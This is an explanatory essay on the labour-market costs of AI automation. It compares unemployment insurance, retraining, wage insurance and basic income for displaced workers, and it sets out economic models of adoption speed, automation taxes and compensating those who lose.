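These results offer little evidence about lawyers or software engineers, because the most common former jobs in the most exposed group included customer service, cashier and office clerk. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the programme mostly serves people with lower incomes, and that the findings do not mean everyone should take a training course. The study follows people for only three quarters after training and leaves out the many trainees whose occupations local offices did not record.

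*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, which Google DeepMind published in May 2026, is less encouraging. It covers more than 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field, and their higher pay may have been a rebound from a temporary low. DeepMind's researchers measured exposure by how routine an occupation's tasks are, while Hyman and colleagues used ratings of what AI could do. Hyman and colleagues also compared participants with matched job seekers, which guards against mistaking a rebound for a gain, so their earnings estimate deserves more weight than a simple before-and-after comparison.

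Both studies include a period when the job market was exceptionally strong, and Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains then. They suggest that employers short of staff take more notice of a training certificate. Training may therefore help least during a wave of layoffs, when workers need it most. In Work Shift, a publication about education and jobs, the researcher Rachel Lipson cautions that training alone cannot make up for a downturn linked to AI. Training places can also run out, which is a bigger problem when people lose their jobs faster.

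Some kinds of training work better than others, and Leibenluft points to sectoral programmes, which prepare people for occupations that local employers are trying to fill and include coaching and help with finding a job. Several studies have found large and lasting gains from them. They are expensive, though, and a programme for medical technicians is useful only where hospitals are hiring them.

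### Wage insurance

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. Unlike unemployment benefits, it starts when the person returns to work. The American version was part of TAA and covered workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Someone who went from $48,000 to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

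The subsidy makes a lower-paid job more attractive, so people should search harder and accept an offer sooner. They could also take jobs that leave them worse off once the subsidy ends. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tests for both effects by comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Because other benefits, such as disability insurance, also change at 50, it subtracts the difference between the same age groups among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

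Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. Most of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs or moved into growing industries more often.

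They also estimate that the programme paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid out less in unemployment benefits. But fewer than 0.3% of new benefit claimants qualified. If millions did, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, and the saving would shrink. The estimate also covers only people around 50, so it may not hold for a 30-year-old programmer.

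A Canadian experiment shows how much eligibility rules matter. It paid workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay, a more generous rate, but only if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few did, and the measured effects were modest.

### Cash without conditions

A cash payment can reach people whom other programmes exclude, such as graduates who never found a first job. The largest recent American trial, run by the research organisation OpenResearch, gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment lowered recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their jobs were no better.

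The payments left recipients much better off financially, since they lost only about $125 of other income for each $1,000 they received. But the payments did not help people into better work, which is what a displaced worker with a permanent drop in pay would need. In a 2017–2018 trial, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found a job. Recipients worked a few days a year more than the comparison group and reported better well-being.

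Neither trial shows what would happen if everyone received a payment, and neither involved people who had lost well-paid jobs. Lehr and Restrepo call unemployment insurance and basic income blunt tools for helping people harmed by a new technology. They estimate that automation of routine jobs hurt about 15% of the workforce, and Chinese imports about 1.5%. A payment to everyone would also go to people who had lost nothing, leaving less of the same budget for those who were harmed.

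### Support for people displaced by AI

Leibenluft wrote in March 2026 that people debating AI had focused on predicting how many jobs it would eliminate and had given far less attention to specific remedies. Members of Congress and AI companies had suggested TAA as a model, but he described no programme already running for people displaced by AI. Casar's plan for publicly funded jobs is also a proposal. A worker who loses a job to AI must therefore rely mainly on the general programmes, unless the employer or a union agreement offers more.

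In the 1960s some unions and employers provided help of that kind through automation funds, which paid for retraining and relocation. The people running the fund at the meatpacker Armour changed the help they offered after early failures. Few office workers today belong to a union that could negotiate such a fund.

### What a worker on $90,000 would get back

Suppose an analyst aged 52 earns $90,000 and loses her job to AI. She spends six months out of work, then takes a job that pays $72,000, a fifth less, and stays for ten years. Assume that her old pay would only have kept up with inflation. Her loss is:

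$45,000 during the search + 10 × $18,000 afterwards = $225,000

This case is realistic. Discounted at 5% a year, the $180,000 she loses after returning to work is worth about 1.5 years of her old pay, close to what Davis and von Wachter found for men who lost their jobs in good times.

The table applies each programme's rules or average results to her.

| Programme | Possible return | What the figure assumes |
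|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | $6,110 to $22,500 | 26 weeks at Mississippi's maximum, or at half her old pay |
| Public retraining | $4,410 to $58,800 | A gain of $1,470 a quarter that lasts three quarters, or the full ten years |
| TAA, if it still accepted new workers | About $50,000 | She qualifies and gains as much as Hyman's average |
| Wage insurance under the old rules | $0 | Her new job pays more than the $50,000 limit |
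| Wage insurance without that limit | $10,000 | Half the pay gap, up to the maximum |
| $1,000 a month for three years | About $31,500 | $36,000 in cash, less $4,500 in lower earnings |

Only unemployment insurance and public retraining were open to new applicants in late 2026. Together they would return at most $81,300, or 36% of her loss, assuming she lived in a state with generous benefits and her gain from training lasted more than ten times as long as anyone has measured. If the gain lasted only the three quarters that Hyman and colleagues observed, the two programmes would return $26,910, or 12%. In Mississippi they would return less than 5%.

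Public programmes would recover a larger share of a lower-paid worker's loss. If the analyst had earned $45,000 and her new job paid $36,000, the same training gain would cover about two-thirds of the yearly gap instead of a third. She would also have qualified for wage insurance under the old rules and received $9,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $200,000 to $160,000 would lose $400,000 over ten years, and unemployment insurance would pay at most $26,390 over 26 weeks, even in Massachusetts.

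## Why faster adoption can cost more

The analyst who lost her $90,000 job found another after six months. If AI had displaced a million people like her in the same year, she would probably have waited longer, because many of them would have competed for the same vacancies and training places. Faster automation can therefore cost more, even if the machines end up doing the same work.

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models this effect in *Too fast to adjust*. In his model, machines eventually take over 35% of all labour tasks, and only the speed of adoption varies.

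### From adoption to displacement

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms take them up, so a graph of adoption over time looks like a stretched S. Levy Yeyati uses a standard formula for this curve:

yearly growth in adoption = speed × share already adopted × share not yet adopted

Adoption here means the share of the final 35% that machines already do, and it starts at 10%. It reaches 90% in 14.6 years at a speed of 0.30 and in 4.4 years at a speed of 1.

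Growth is fastest halfway through, when both shares are one half and their product is a quarter:

peak displacement per year = 0.35 × speed ÷ 4

The slow path displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year, and the fast path displaces 8.75%. In an American labour force of about 170 million, that is 4.5 million people a year on the slow path and nearly 15 million on the fast one. Each path displaces about 54 million people over the whole transition.

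These totals are probably too high, because the model counts every 1% of tasks automated as 1% of workers displaced. A law firm that automates a third of each lawyer's work does not have to dismiss a third of its lawyers.

### The queue for new work

After losing their jobs, people in the model look for work, retrain or earn a new licence. Instructors, course places and vacancies limit how many can finish in a year, and that limit is the economy's adjustment capacity:

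people finishing per year = capacity × (1 − *e*^(−1.26 × queue ÷ capacity))

The queue is everyone still looking or retraining. The number 1.26 is the yearly rate at which each person would finish if there were no queue, and Levy Yeyati takes it from federal training records. The average wait is one year divided by the rate, so with no queue it is about ten months. In his main case, capacity is 2.625% of the workforce a year. The formula then gives these results:

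| Queue (share of workforce) | People finishing per year | Rate per person | Average wait if the queue stays this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.48 | 25 months |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.26 | 46 months |

Doubling the queue from 5% to 10% barely raises the number of people who finish, so each of them waits nearly twice as long.

Long waits lead some displaced workers to leave the labour force. In the model, they occasionally get the chance to do so, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early, and they take it if it seems better than waiting. Fast adoption makes waiting less attractive because the queue is longer. It also sends more retrained people into the same occupations at once, which lowers pay there.

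Levy Yeyati used a 2024 government survey to set the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force. Among those who had either found a job or stopped looking, about 4% of people aged 20 to 34 had left, compared with 6% of those aged 35 to 54 and 18% of those aged 55 to 67. The average was 8%, and he assumes that the slow path produces the same share. To estimate how strongly people respond to worse prospects, he used research on unemployment benefits, which found that ten extra weeks of benefits lowered a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%.

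On the fast path, 26% of displaced workers leave. In the American example, that is about 14 million people instead of 4 million. With half the capacity, the share rises to 24% even on the slow path and 45% on the fast one.

### How large the gain has to be

Fast adoption also brings the productivity gain sooner. Under the S-curve formula, the slow path gives up about six years' worth of the full gain, before discounting later years. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the full gain must be for the faster path to be worth its extra costs.

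If only market output counts, the gain needed to break even is 12.0%. Lost work by people who leave the labour force accounts for 8.1 points, and extra time spent looking for work or retraining accounts for most of the rest. But people who stop working gain free time. Levy Yeyati values it at 58% of their lost earnings, the figure from Mas and Pallais's experiment, so only 42% of the loss from leaving counts. This lowers the 8.1 points to about 3.4 and the break-even gain to 7.2%, which he calls the welfare threshold.

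Both thresholds depend on how many people the economy can move into new work:

| Capacity (share of workforce per year) | Gain needed, counting free time | Gain needed, market output only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again at the lowest capacity because so many people leave even on the slow path that going faster adds less harm. Both paths are harmful in an unprepared country, so the lower thresholds do not make it a good place for rapid automation.

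Levy Yeyati compares the thresholds with three outside estimates of the productivity gain: 1.4%, from workers' reported hours, and lower and upper figures of 4.1% and 9.4% from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the main capacity, only the highest estimate exceeds the welfare threshold, and none exceeds the output threshold. If capacity were twice as large, both OECD figures would exceed the welfare threshold.

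The OECD estimates date from 2024, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then. The break-even thresholds are more useful than the comparison, because they show how much cheaper than people the machines would need to be. By the rule for small changes, the gain is roughly the wage share of costs (60%) times the share of work that machines newly take over (31.5%) times the cost saving. The faster path then breaks even on welfare if machines do the work for about 38% less than people, and on output if they do it for about 63% less. Savings that large seem plausible for drafting and routine analysis, but less so where people have to check everything the AI produces.

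### Which assumptions matter most

The welfare threshold depends heavily on how much work machines eventually take over. It falls from 7.2% to 3.8% if they take over 25% of tasks instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if they take over 45%. More automation would also bring a larger gain. But scaling the outside estimates Levy Yeyati uses in proportion to the share of tasks automated still leaves the upper OECD figure above the threshold and the lower one below it in each case.

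The threshold also depends on the value of free time. It is 9.5% if free time is worth 30% of lost earnings and 6.1% if free time is worth 72%. Changing the shape of the queue formula or how easily growing occupations absorb people keeps the threshold between about 7% and 8%.

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, however. Levy Yeyati sets it at 2.625% because that equals peak displacement on the slow path. In the United States that would be 4.5 million people a year, but federal programmes trained 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year. Most people who lose a job find another without formal training, so capacity could be well above 4.5 million. But it could be much lower for people whose whole occupation is shrinking, since McKinsey estimates that only about one in seven of them could move to other work with little or no retraining.

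Some of the model's simplifications exaggerate the cost of speed. People in the model do not get closer to retirement as they wait, so it can overstate the earnings they lose by leaving. It also gives no value to free time while they are still looking. However, the model understates the cost of speed when it omits skills that were useful only in the old job, because losing them a decade earlier is costly.

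The early American evidence also looks different from the model. Employers have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced staff, and students can switch fields before joining any queue. If firms keep adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners, a fast transition should push fewer people out of the labour force than Levy Yeyati predicts, though it may leave more young people without a first job in their field.

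### Costs that fall on other workers

When the queue already holds 5% of the workforce, a person who joins it can expect to finish at a rate of 0.48 a year. But each newcomer raises the total number of people finishing by only 0.11 a year, because they take places that others would have had. This is an externality, since the firm that dismisses the worker does not compensate others in the queue for their longer wait.

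Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs 2.51 years of average earnings, of which the worker loses 1.22 and other people in the queue lose 1.29. Doubling capacity cuts the loss to others to 0.31 years. If the firm waits five years, the loss to others falls to 0.46 and the total to 1.22.

Suppose average earnings are $60,000, and an insurer would gain $30,000 by replacing a claims clerk now instead of in five years. Waiting would be better for society because it would reduce the cost to workers by about $78,000, from $151,000 to $73,000. But if the insurer bears none of the cost to workers, it will replace the clerk now. Even if it compensated the clerk in full, it would still have no reason to consider the cost to the other people in the queue.

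### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Firms would have a second reason to automate too quickly even if the queue never grew. In *Inefficient Automation* (2024), Beraja and Zorzi start from the fact that displaced workers' income usually drops at once and recovers only partly and slowly. Many of these workers would like to borrow against their future pay, but banks rarely lend to people without a job.

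A clerk whose pay drops from $45,000 to $25,000, and who expects to earn $40,000 in five years, might give up $1,500 of that future pay for an extra $1,000 today. A firm that can borrow at 2% would give up only about $1,100 in five years for the same $1,000. The firm therefore puts more weight on profits in the distant future than the clerk does, and it invests in machines that lower her pay now in return for more output later. Slowing that investment leaves her with more money in the years when she needs it most.

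Beraja and Zorzi show that a government can have reason to slow automation even if it does not care about inequality. In theory, a tax on automation combined with programmes that influence how workers change jobs could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

Their numerical version uses only the tax and simulates the automation of routine American jobs from 1980 onwards. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without the tax and in 22 years with the best tax. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and fades to zero by year 25. It benefits workers in automated occupations as much as consuming 0.80% more throughout their lives would. On the same measure, other workers lose 0.19%, later generations lose 0.08%, and the overall gain is 0.20%.

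The overall gain from slowing automation is small and uncertain. The published version of *Inefficient Automation* puts it at 0.20%, but Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper of the same name put it at about 4%. The published model is fitted to a change that took decades, and Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing when the pay gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did in the past. If AI displaces people within a few years, the case for slowing on these grounds should be stronger than a 0.20% gain would make it.

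### Displaced workers as customers

Displaced workers also spend less, which hurts the firms that sell to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms can automate so much that even their owners end up poorer.

In an example using their illustrative figures, AI does a $50,000 job for $15,000, so the firm saves $35,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and is left $35,000 short. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses only $2,500, and its rivals lose the other $15,000.

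Converting a job to AI also costs money, and some jobs cost more to convert than others. Each firm will automate any job that costs less than $32,500 to convert, but the seven firms together would earn the most if they automated only jobs that cost less than $17,500. Every firm can see this but still has reason to automate the more expensive jobs, because holding back would not stop its rivals. With a very large number of firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximize its profits.

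Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax of $15,000 per automated job would solve the problem in this example. A universal basic income would raise people's spending, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change what a firm gains by automating one more job. Better retraining would help by raising the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. If their new jobs paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little.

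The argument depends on money leaving the industry. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits there. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend some of it, the excess automation shrinks but usually remains. Their calculation also counts money flows, so it understates what customers gain from cheaper products. A government can make up for lost spending in the economy as a whole, as the American tax cut of 1964 probably did. The effect is therefore most worrying where displacement is fast, new jobs come slowly and governments fail to support demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of it, but displacement has not been large or fast enough to test this.

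### When expectations decide the outcome

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to a city's law offices, design studios and accountants, all of which already use AI. A firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with AI, which lets it charge more but commits it to a fixed payroll. Or it can replace part of the team with AI that it pays for by use.

In this invented example, a full team costs $1 million a year and AI can replace half of it. A firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, while an automated firm keeps 60 cents. Staff spend half their pay in the city, so each firm sells $1.8 million if all the others keep their teams and $1.55 million if all the others automate. These are the firm's profits:

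| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $620,000 | $395,000 |
| This firm automates | $580,000 | $430,000 |

This firm does best by matching the others, keeping its team if they keep theirs and automating if they automate. Either outcome can last, although every firm earns $190,000 more in the city where all of them keep their teams. In the poorer city, firms automate to survive weak sales, and none of them gains by rebuilding its team alone.

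Expectations matter because firms reorganise at different times. A firm that expects other offices to cut staff may cut its own before sales fall, and those cuts help make the forecast come true. Two cities with the same AI and the same number of specialists could therefore end up differently because their firms had different expectations.

Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, with the payments adding up to zero. Electric-car credits in California and China already work similarly, because carmakers that sell too few electric cars have to buy credits from those that sell more. Once every firm has rebuilt its team, nobody pays, and the better outcome can sustain itself. If few teams are left, however, rebuilding may cost more than it is worth.

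The danger shrinks as displaced workers find new work, provided they keep spending their pay locally. The danger also depends on teams earning more per dollar of sales than AI does alone. If AI becomes good enough to remove that advantage, automation is the only stable outcome and a temporary payment will not preserve the teams. In this model, the money that firms pay for AI also leaves the city. In a country where the AI companies are based, some of it would come back as wages, taxes or spending, so the argument is stronger for places that import their AI.

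### Temporary taxes

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo also favour a temporary tax, but mainly to protect people whose income drops during the transition. They estimate that only 2.7% of Americans in routine jobs moved into unaffected occupations each year. At that rate, half would still be in the affected jobs after about 26 years.

By one estimate, automation lowered affected workers' incomes by about 12% between 1985 and 2000, and the loss lasted until around 2025. Over their lives, it left them 1% to 3% worse off. Under the same estimate, the best tax on the machines would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, then faded gradually, reaching 1% by 2020 in the fastest scenario. This tax would have removed the workers' loss and in some cases left them up to 1% better off.

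The same method suggests that Colombia opened its markets too quickly. Starting in 1990, the country cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% within two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later, because workers were moving between jobs at only about 3% a year. The rapid cut would have made sense if they had moved at 20% a year.

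A tax on using machines raises money that the government can give back to people, but slowing the machines' improvement does not. Suppose a clerk processes a claim for $10 and a machine does it for $4. A 6% tax adds 24 cents, which the government collects. If slower invention makes the machine cost $4.24 instead, nobody receives the 24 cents. The tax mainly deters so-so automation, such as a machine that does the job for $9.50 and would cost slightly more than the clerk after tax. Society loses little when a firm puts off buying that machine, because it would save only 50 cents per claim.

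Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technological progress itself, even without a tax. Their results therefore support temporarily taxing the use of AI, but not delaying AI research to protect jobs.

A small tax may do little to slow AI adoption. If processing a claim costs $10 with a clerk and ten cents with a program, a 10% tax on the program adds one cent and will not delay a layoff. Making the program as expensive as the clerk would take a 9,900% tax, which would stop firms from using AI for many tasks that nobody does now. The past estimates suit machines that are moderately cheaper than people and may be a poor guide to AI that is almost free.

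### What a slower pace would cost

Anyone arguing for slower adoption has to count the benefits it delays. On Levy Yeyati's slow path, society loses six years' worth of a 7.2% gain in output, which is about 43% of one year's output before discounting. If AI raised output by 50%, as in the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's calculation for all cognitive work, the loss would be about three years' output. A gain that large would exceed every threshold in Levy Yeyati's main calculations, although AI that powerful would probably displace more people than he assumes. The case for slowing is therefore strongest if AI displaces many people for a moderate gain. Delay can also cause losses that higher output later cannot make up for, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug.

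A country that slows down alone may also lose the work to foreign firms. A Chicago bank can have its contracts drafted almost anywhere, so an Illinois tax on drafting software might put just as many local drafters out of work and send the profits abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions. But border charges are harder to apply to a contract that arrives by email than to imported steel, which customs officers can weigh, because nobody can easily tell whether a machine wrote the contract. Foreign competition is a smaller problem for services that people must provide in person, such as nursing.

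Governments would also struggle to choose the right tax, because economists disagree about what it should correct:

| Model | Reason to act | Charge | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | 5% to 7% of investment in automation | Fades out over about 25 years |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Incomes fall while workers slowly change jobs | 7.5% to 10% on the machines | Down to 1% after 35 years in the fastest scenario |
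| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Firms lose customers | $15,000 per automated job in the example | Until displaced workers recover their incomes |
| Banerjee and Wang | Automation becomes self-fulfilling | Payments from automated firms to firms with full teams | Until firms have rebuilt their teams |

A tax office would have trouble deciding what counts as automation, because the same program can draft a whole contract at one firm and suggest clauses to a lawyer at another. Firms would also have an incentive to describe their software as assistance. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the office could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how much a firm automates, and that even an imprecise tax could do some good.

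Timing a tax may be even harder. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, displacement peaks about 2.2 years after the start, so a legislature that spent three years debating a tax would introduce it after the peak and could slow firms down just as the queue was shrinking. A simpler first step is to stop encouraging automation through the tax system. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that American tax rules favour automation, and they suggest temporarily lowering such subsidies, much as South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation.

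A slower pace also cannot fix every harm. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which junior jobs prepare people for better ones. If machines that are barely cheaper than people take over the junior work, fewer people gain experience and output is lower even after the economy has adjusted, so a temporary tax would only postpone the loss. If the machines are much cheaper, output and welfare rise instead.

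### Support instead of a slower pace

Lehr and Restrepo agree that targeted help for displaced workers would be better than a tax on machines if governments could identify the right people. Such help would let firms automate wherever it is profitable without leaving those workers poorer. But officials would have to distinguish people displaced by technology from people who lost their jobs for other reasons, and American trade assistance did this kind of sorting badly.

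Expanding adjustment capacity avoids that difficulty, because anyone who loses a job can use a better employment service or an extra nursing course. In *Too fast to adjust*, doubling capacity from the start lowers the gain that fast adoption needs to be worthwhile from 7.2% to 3.4%. Capacity that grows by 5% a year lowers it only to 6.5%, so most of the benefit comes from having the places ready before the job losses begin. The model leaves out what the extra places cost and whether the courses work, and past results of public retraining have been mixed.

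Government loans could also relieve the borrowing problem. If displaced workers could live on these loans and repay them from later earnings, firms' impatience to automate would do less harm. Longer unemployment benefits would help too, and would lead some people to keep looking for work.

Beraja and Zorzi find a case for slowing automation even when workers get generous support. In the 2022 version of their work, they modelled a lump-sum payment of $10,000 to each worker whose job was automated, the most that one part of the American trade programme paid. This raised welfare by less than slowing automation did, because a single payment runs out while many people are still poor and unable to borrow. Combining the payment with a tax produced large gains.

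The published version replaces the lump sum with wage supplements. To help displaced workers as much as the best automation tax does, the government would have to give them an average of about $19,000 each, or about $1.1 trillion in total. Even if it charged other workers what the automation tax would have cost them, it would still be about $923 billion short. By comparison, Beraja and Zorzi value a permanent trade assistance programme with its 2022 budget of $551 million a year at only $27.6 billion.

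## How the gains are divided, and whether the losers are compensated

The people who gain from automation are the obvious ones to pay for supporting displaced workers. A change passes the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, if the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain, even if they never do. A Pareto improvement is a stricter standard, because nobody can actually end up worse off.

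Suppose 100 workers earn 100 each. AI then raises the pay of 80 of them to 110 and lowers the pay of the other 20 to 75:

net gain = (80 × 10) − (20 × 25) = 800 − 500 = 300

The change passes the test. If the winners give the losers the 500, the losers are back at 100 and each winner still has 103.75, which is a Pareto improvement. If the winners keep it, total income is the same, but 20 people have lost a quarter of their pay.

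Moving the money also wastes some of it. Officials have to run the scheme, some people avoid the tax, and others work less because they keep less of what they earn. If delivering each unit to a loser wastes another 0.3 units, the winners pay 650 and end up with about 101.9 each. If it wastes more than 0.6 units, full compensation costs the winners more than the 800 they gained. Anyone who says that automation is good if people share the gains is therefore assuming that sharing them is fairly cheap.

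The result also depends on what the losers would otherwise have earned. If everyone's pay would have reached 103 without AI, the winners have gained 560 and the losers have lost 560, so fully compensating the losers would use up all of the winners' gains.

American programmes would replace at most 36% of what the analyst lost with her $90,000 job. At that rate, each loser in this example would end up with 84.

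### Why governments cannot simply send the money

In the model in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022), a government that could give each person a fixed sum, regardless of how much that person then chose to earn, could share the gains without waste and would have no reason to tax robots. A government that could not redistribute at all might prefer to do without the technology. Real governments are in between, because they can tax income but usually cannot tell who lost income because of a machine.

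Paying everyone the same amount avoids the need to identify the losers, but it can require a very high tax. If the government in the example taxed all pay at one rate and divided the revenue equally, the rate would have to be 89% to bring the losers back to 100. Most of the money would go back to the people who had paid it. At that rate many people would stop working, and the resulting loss would almost certainly use up the gain. If officials could identify the losers, a 6% tax on the winners would be enough. A universal payment becomes more practical as the gain gets larger. If AI had raised average income to 150 instead of 103, a 33% tax would be enough.

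Targeting people by income also lets high-wage workers qualify by working less, a problem at the centre of the model in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017). Suppose a clerk earns $30,000 by working 1,500 hours at $20 an hour, and the government tops up incomes at that level by $25,000. A lawyer who charges $100 an hour can earn $30,000 in 300 hours and collect the same top-up. The more generous the payment, the more lawyers will do this, which limits what the government can offer clerks.

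### Taxing the workers who gain

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out whom to tax and how the tax has to change as AI improves. In their model, pay for work that AI can also do, such as customer service, routine coding and legal clerking, falls with the price of AI because firms can use AI instead. Pay for people who build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, grows faster than the economy because AI companies and other employers compete for them. Doctors, teachers and managers use AI but neither build it nor compete with it, and their pay grows at the same rate as the economy.

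In Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on the builders funds payments to the people whom AI replaces. Keeping the replaced workers at their old pay requires a tax rate that first rises and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the replaced workers' pay shrinks. Sharing the gain equally requires a rate that keeps rising.

The table gives both rates for a simple case of their model that leaves out the doctors and teachers, assumes equal numbers of builders and replaced workers, and starts with everyone earning 100. If AI becomes *A* times as productive as when firms first adopted it, the replaced workers earn 100 ÷ √*A* before tax and the builders earn 100 × √*A*.

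| AI productivity (*A*) | Replaced workers' pay | Builders' pay | Tax on builders that restores the old pay | Tax on builders that shares the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 16% | 48% |

These rates assume that everyone works the same hours whatever the tax, so sharing wastes nothing. If sharing does waste something, compensation is hardest at the start, when pay first begins to fall and a government has the least to share. When AI is twice as productive, the builders have gained 41 and the replaced workers have lost 29, so full compensation is impossible if more than about 0.4 units are wasted for each unit the workers receive. When AI is four times as productive, the limit is one unit.

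In this model, people who retrain earn more, but retraining does not narrow the pay gap between AI builders and the workers AI replaces. If more people learn to build AI, builders' pay falls, but AI also gets cheaper, which lowers the replaced workers' pay too.

Taxing AI companies' profits also does not remove the need to tax highly paid workers. Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI and charges more for it. As a result, fewer firms adopt it, replaced workers lose less, and output is lower. In a simulation with the same proportions as the table, the company's profits cover the replaced workers' losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start. Before then, the government also has to tax the builders to cover the losses.

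### Taxing machines in the long run

A tax on machines can make compensation cheaper by narrowing the pay gap between lawyers and clerks. If the tax lowered a lawyer's rate from $100 to $80 an hour, the lawyer would have to work 375 hours instead of 300 to earn a clerk's income, so working less to qualify for a clerk's compensation would be less attractive.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best tax on robots is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps routine workers who chose their occupation before robots arrived and can no longer change it. Once they retire, everyone in the workforce has been able to choose work that robots make more valuable, and treating routine workers generously would only discourage young people from training for that work. Automation raises total revenue in this model, so a robot tax isn't needed for the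 reason Bill Gates has proposed one, which is to replace the revenue that governments lose when people lose their jobs.

This plan works only if governments keep a promise to stop taxing robots, but each later government would do better by taxing them again to help the routine workers of its own time. The case for a long-run tax of zero also depends on young people being able to tell which occupations machines will complement. That was easier with industrial robots than it is for a student who spends eight years training as a radiologist while AI improves.

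Costinot and Werning estimate the best tax on robots from evidence on how robots changed American pay between 1990 and 2007. The published version of their study puts it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022) in *Should we tax robots?* The rate may fall further as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects pay less. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". In an earlier version, Costinot and Werning also conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even if a government has only limited ways to redistribute. But they judge progress by society's overall welfare, which can rise while some workers lose.

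Industrial robots mostly replaced routine factory work. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) ask what changes when machines replace mental work. They assume that some people are better at mental work and others at manual work. As long as mental work pays better, the government in their model wants to redistribute towards manual workers. AI helps by lowering the pay of mental work relative to manual work. The best policy at this stage is to subsidise AI and tax other machinery.

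The answer reverses once AI has lowered the pay of mental work so much that people who do it start to consider manual jobs. The government should then tax AI and subsidise manual work. A universal basic income does not change either result. Growiec and colleagues think AI could soon reach this point, but they do not estimate a date or a tax rate.

Reducing inequality and compensating losers are different goals. If AI cuts a lawyer's income from $200,000 to $160,000, the gap between the lawyer and a cleaner shrinks, which a government that cares about inequality may welcome. A Pareto improvement, in which nobody ends up worse off, would require paying the lawyer $40,000 a year.

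### Workers' share of national income

So far, both the winners and the losers have mostly been workers. Automation also moves income from workers to the people who own the machines. Suppose making a product takes ten tasks that cost $10 each, and people do six of them while machines do four, so wages are 60% of the cost. If a machine takes over one of the six and does it for $4, wages are $50 out of $94, or 53%. If one of the existing machines improves instead and does its task for $4, wages are $60 out of $94, or 64%.

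Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, find the same difference between improving machines and automating more tasks in a model of the whole economy. Better machines for tasks already automated can raise or lower the labour share, depending on how easily machines can replace people. Automating more tasks always lowers it in the long run. Their model leaves out the new tasks that technology can create for people, which would push the share back up.

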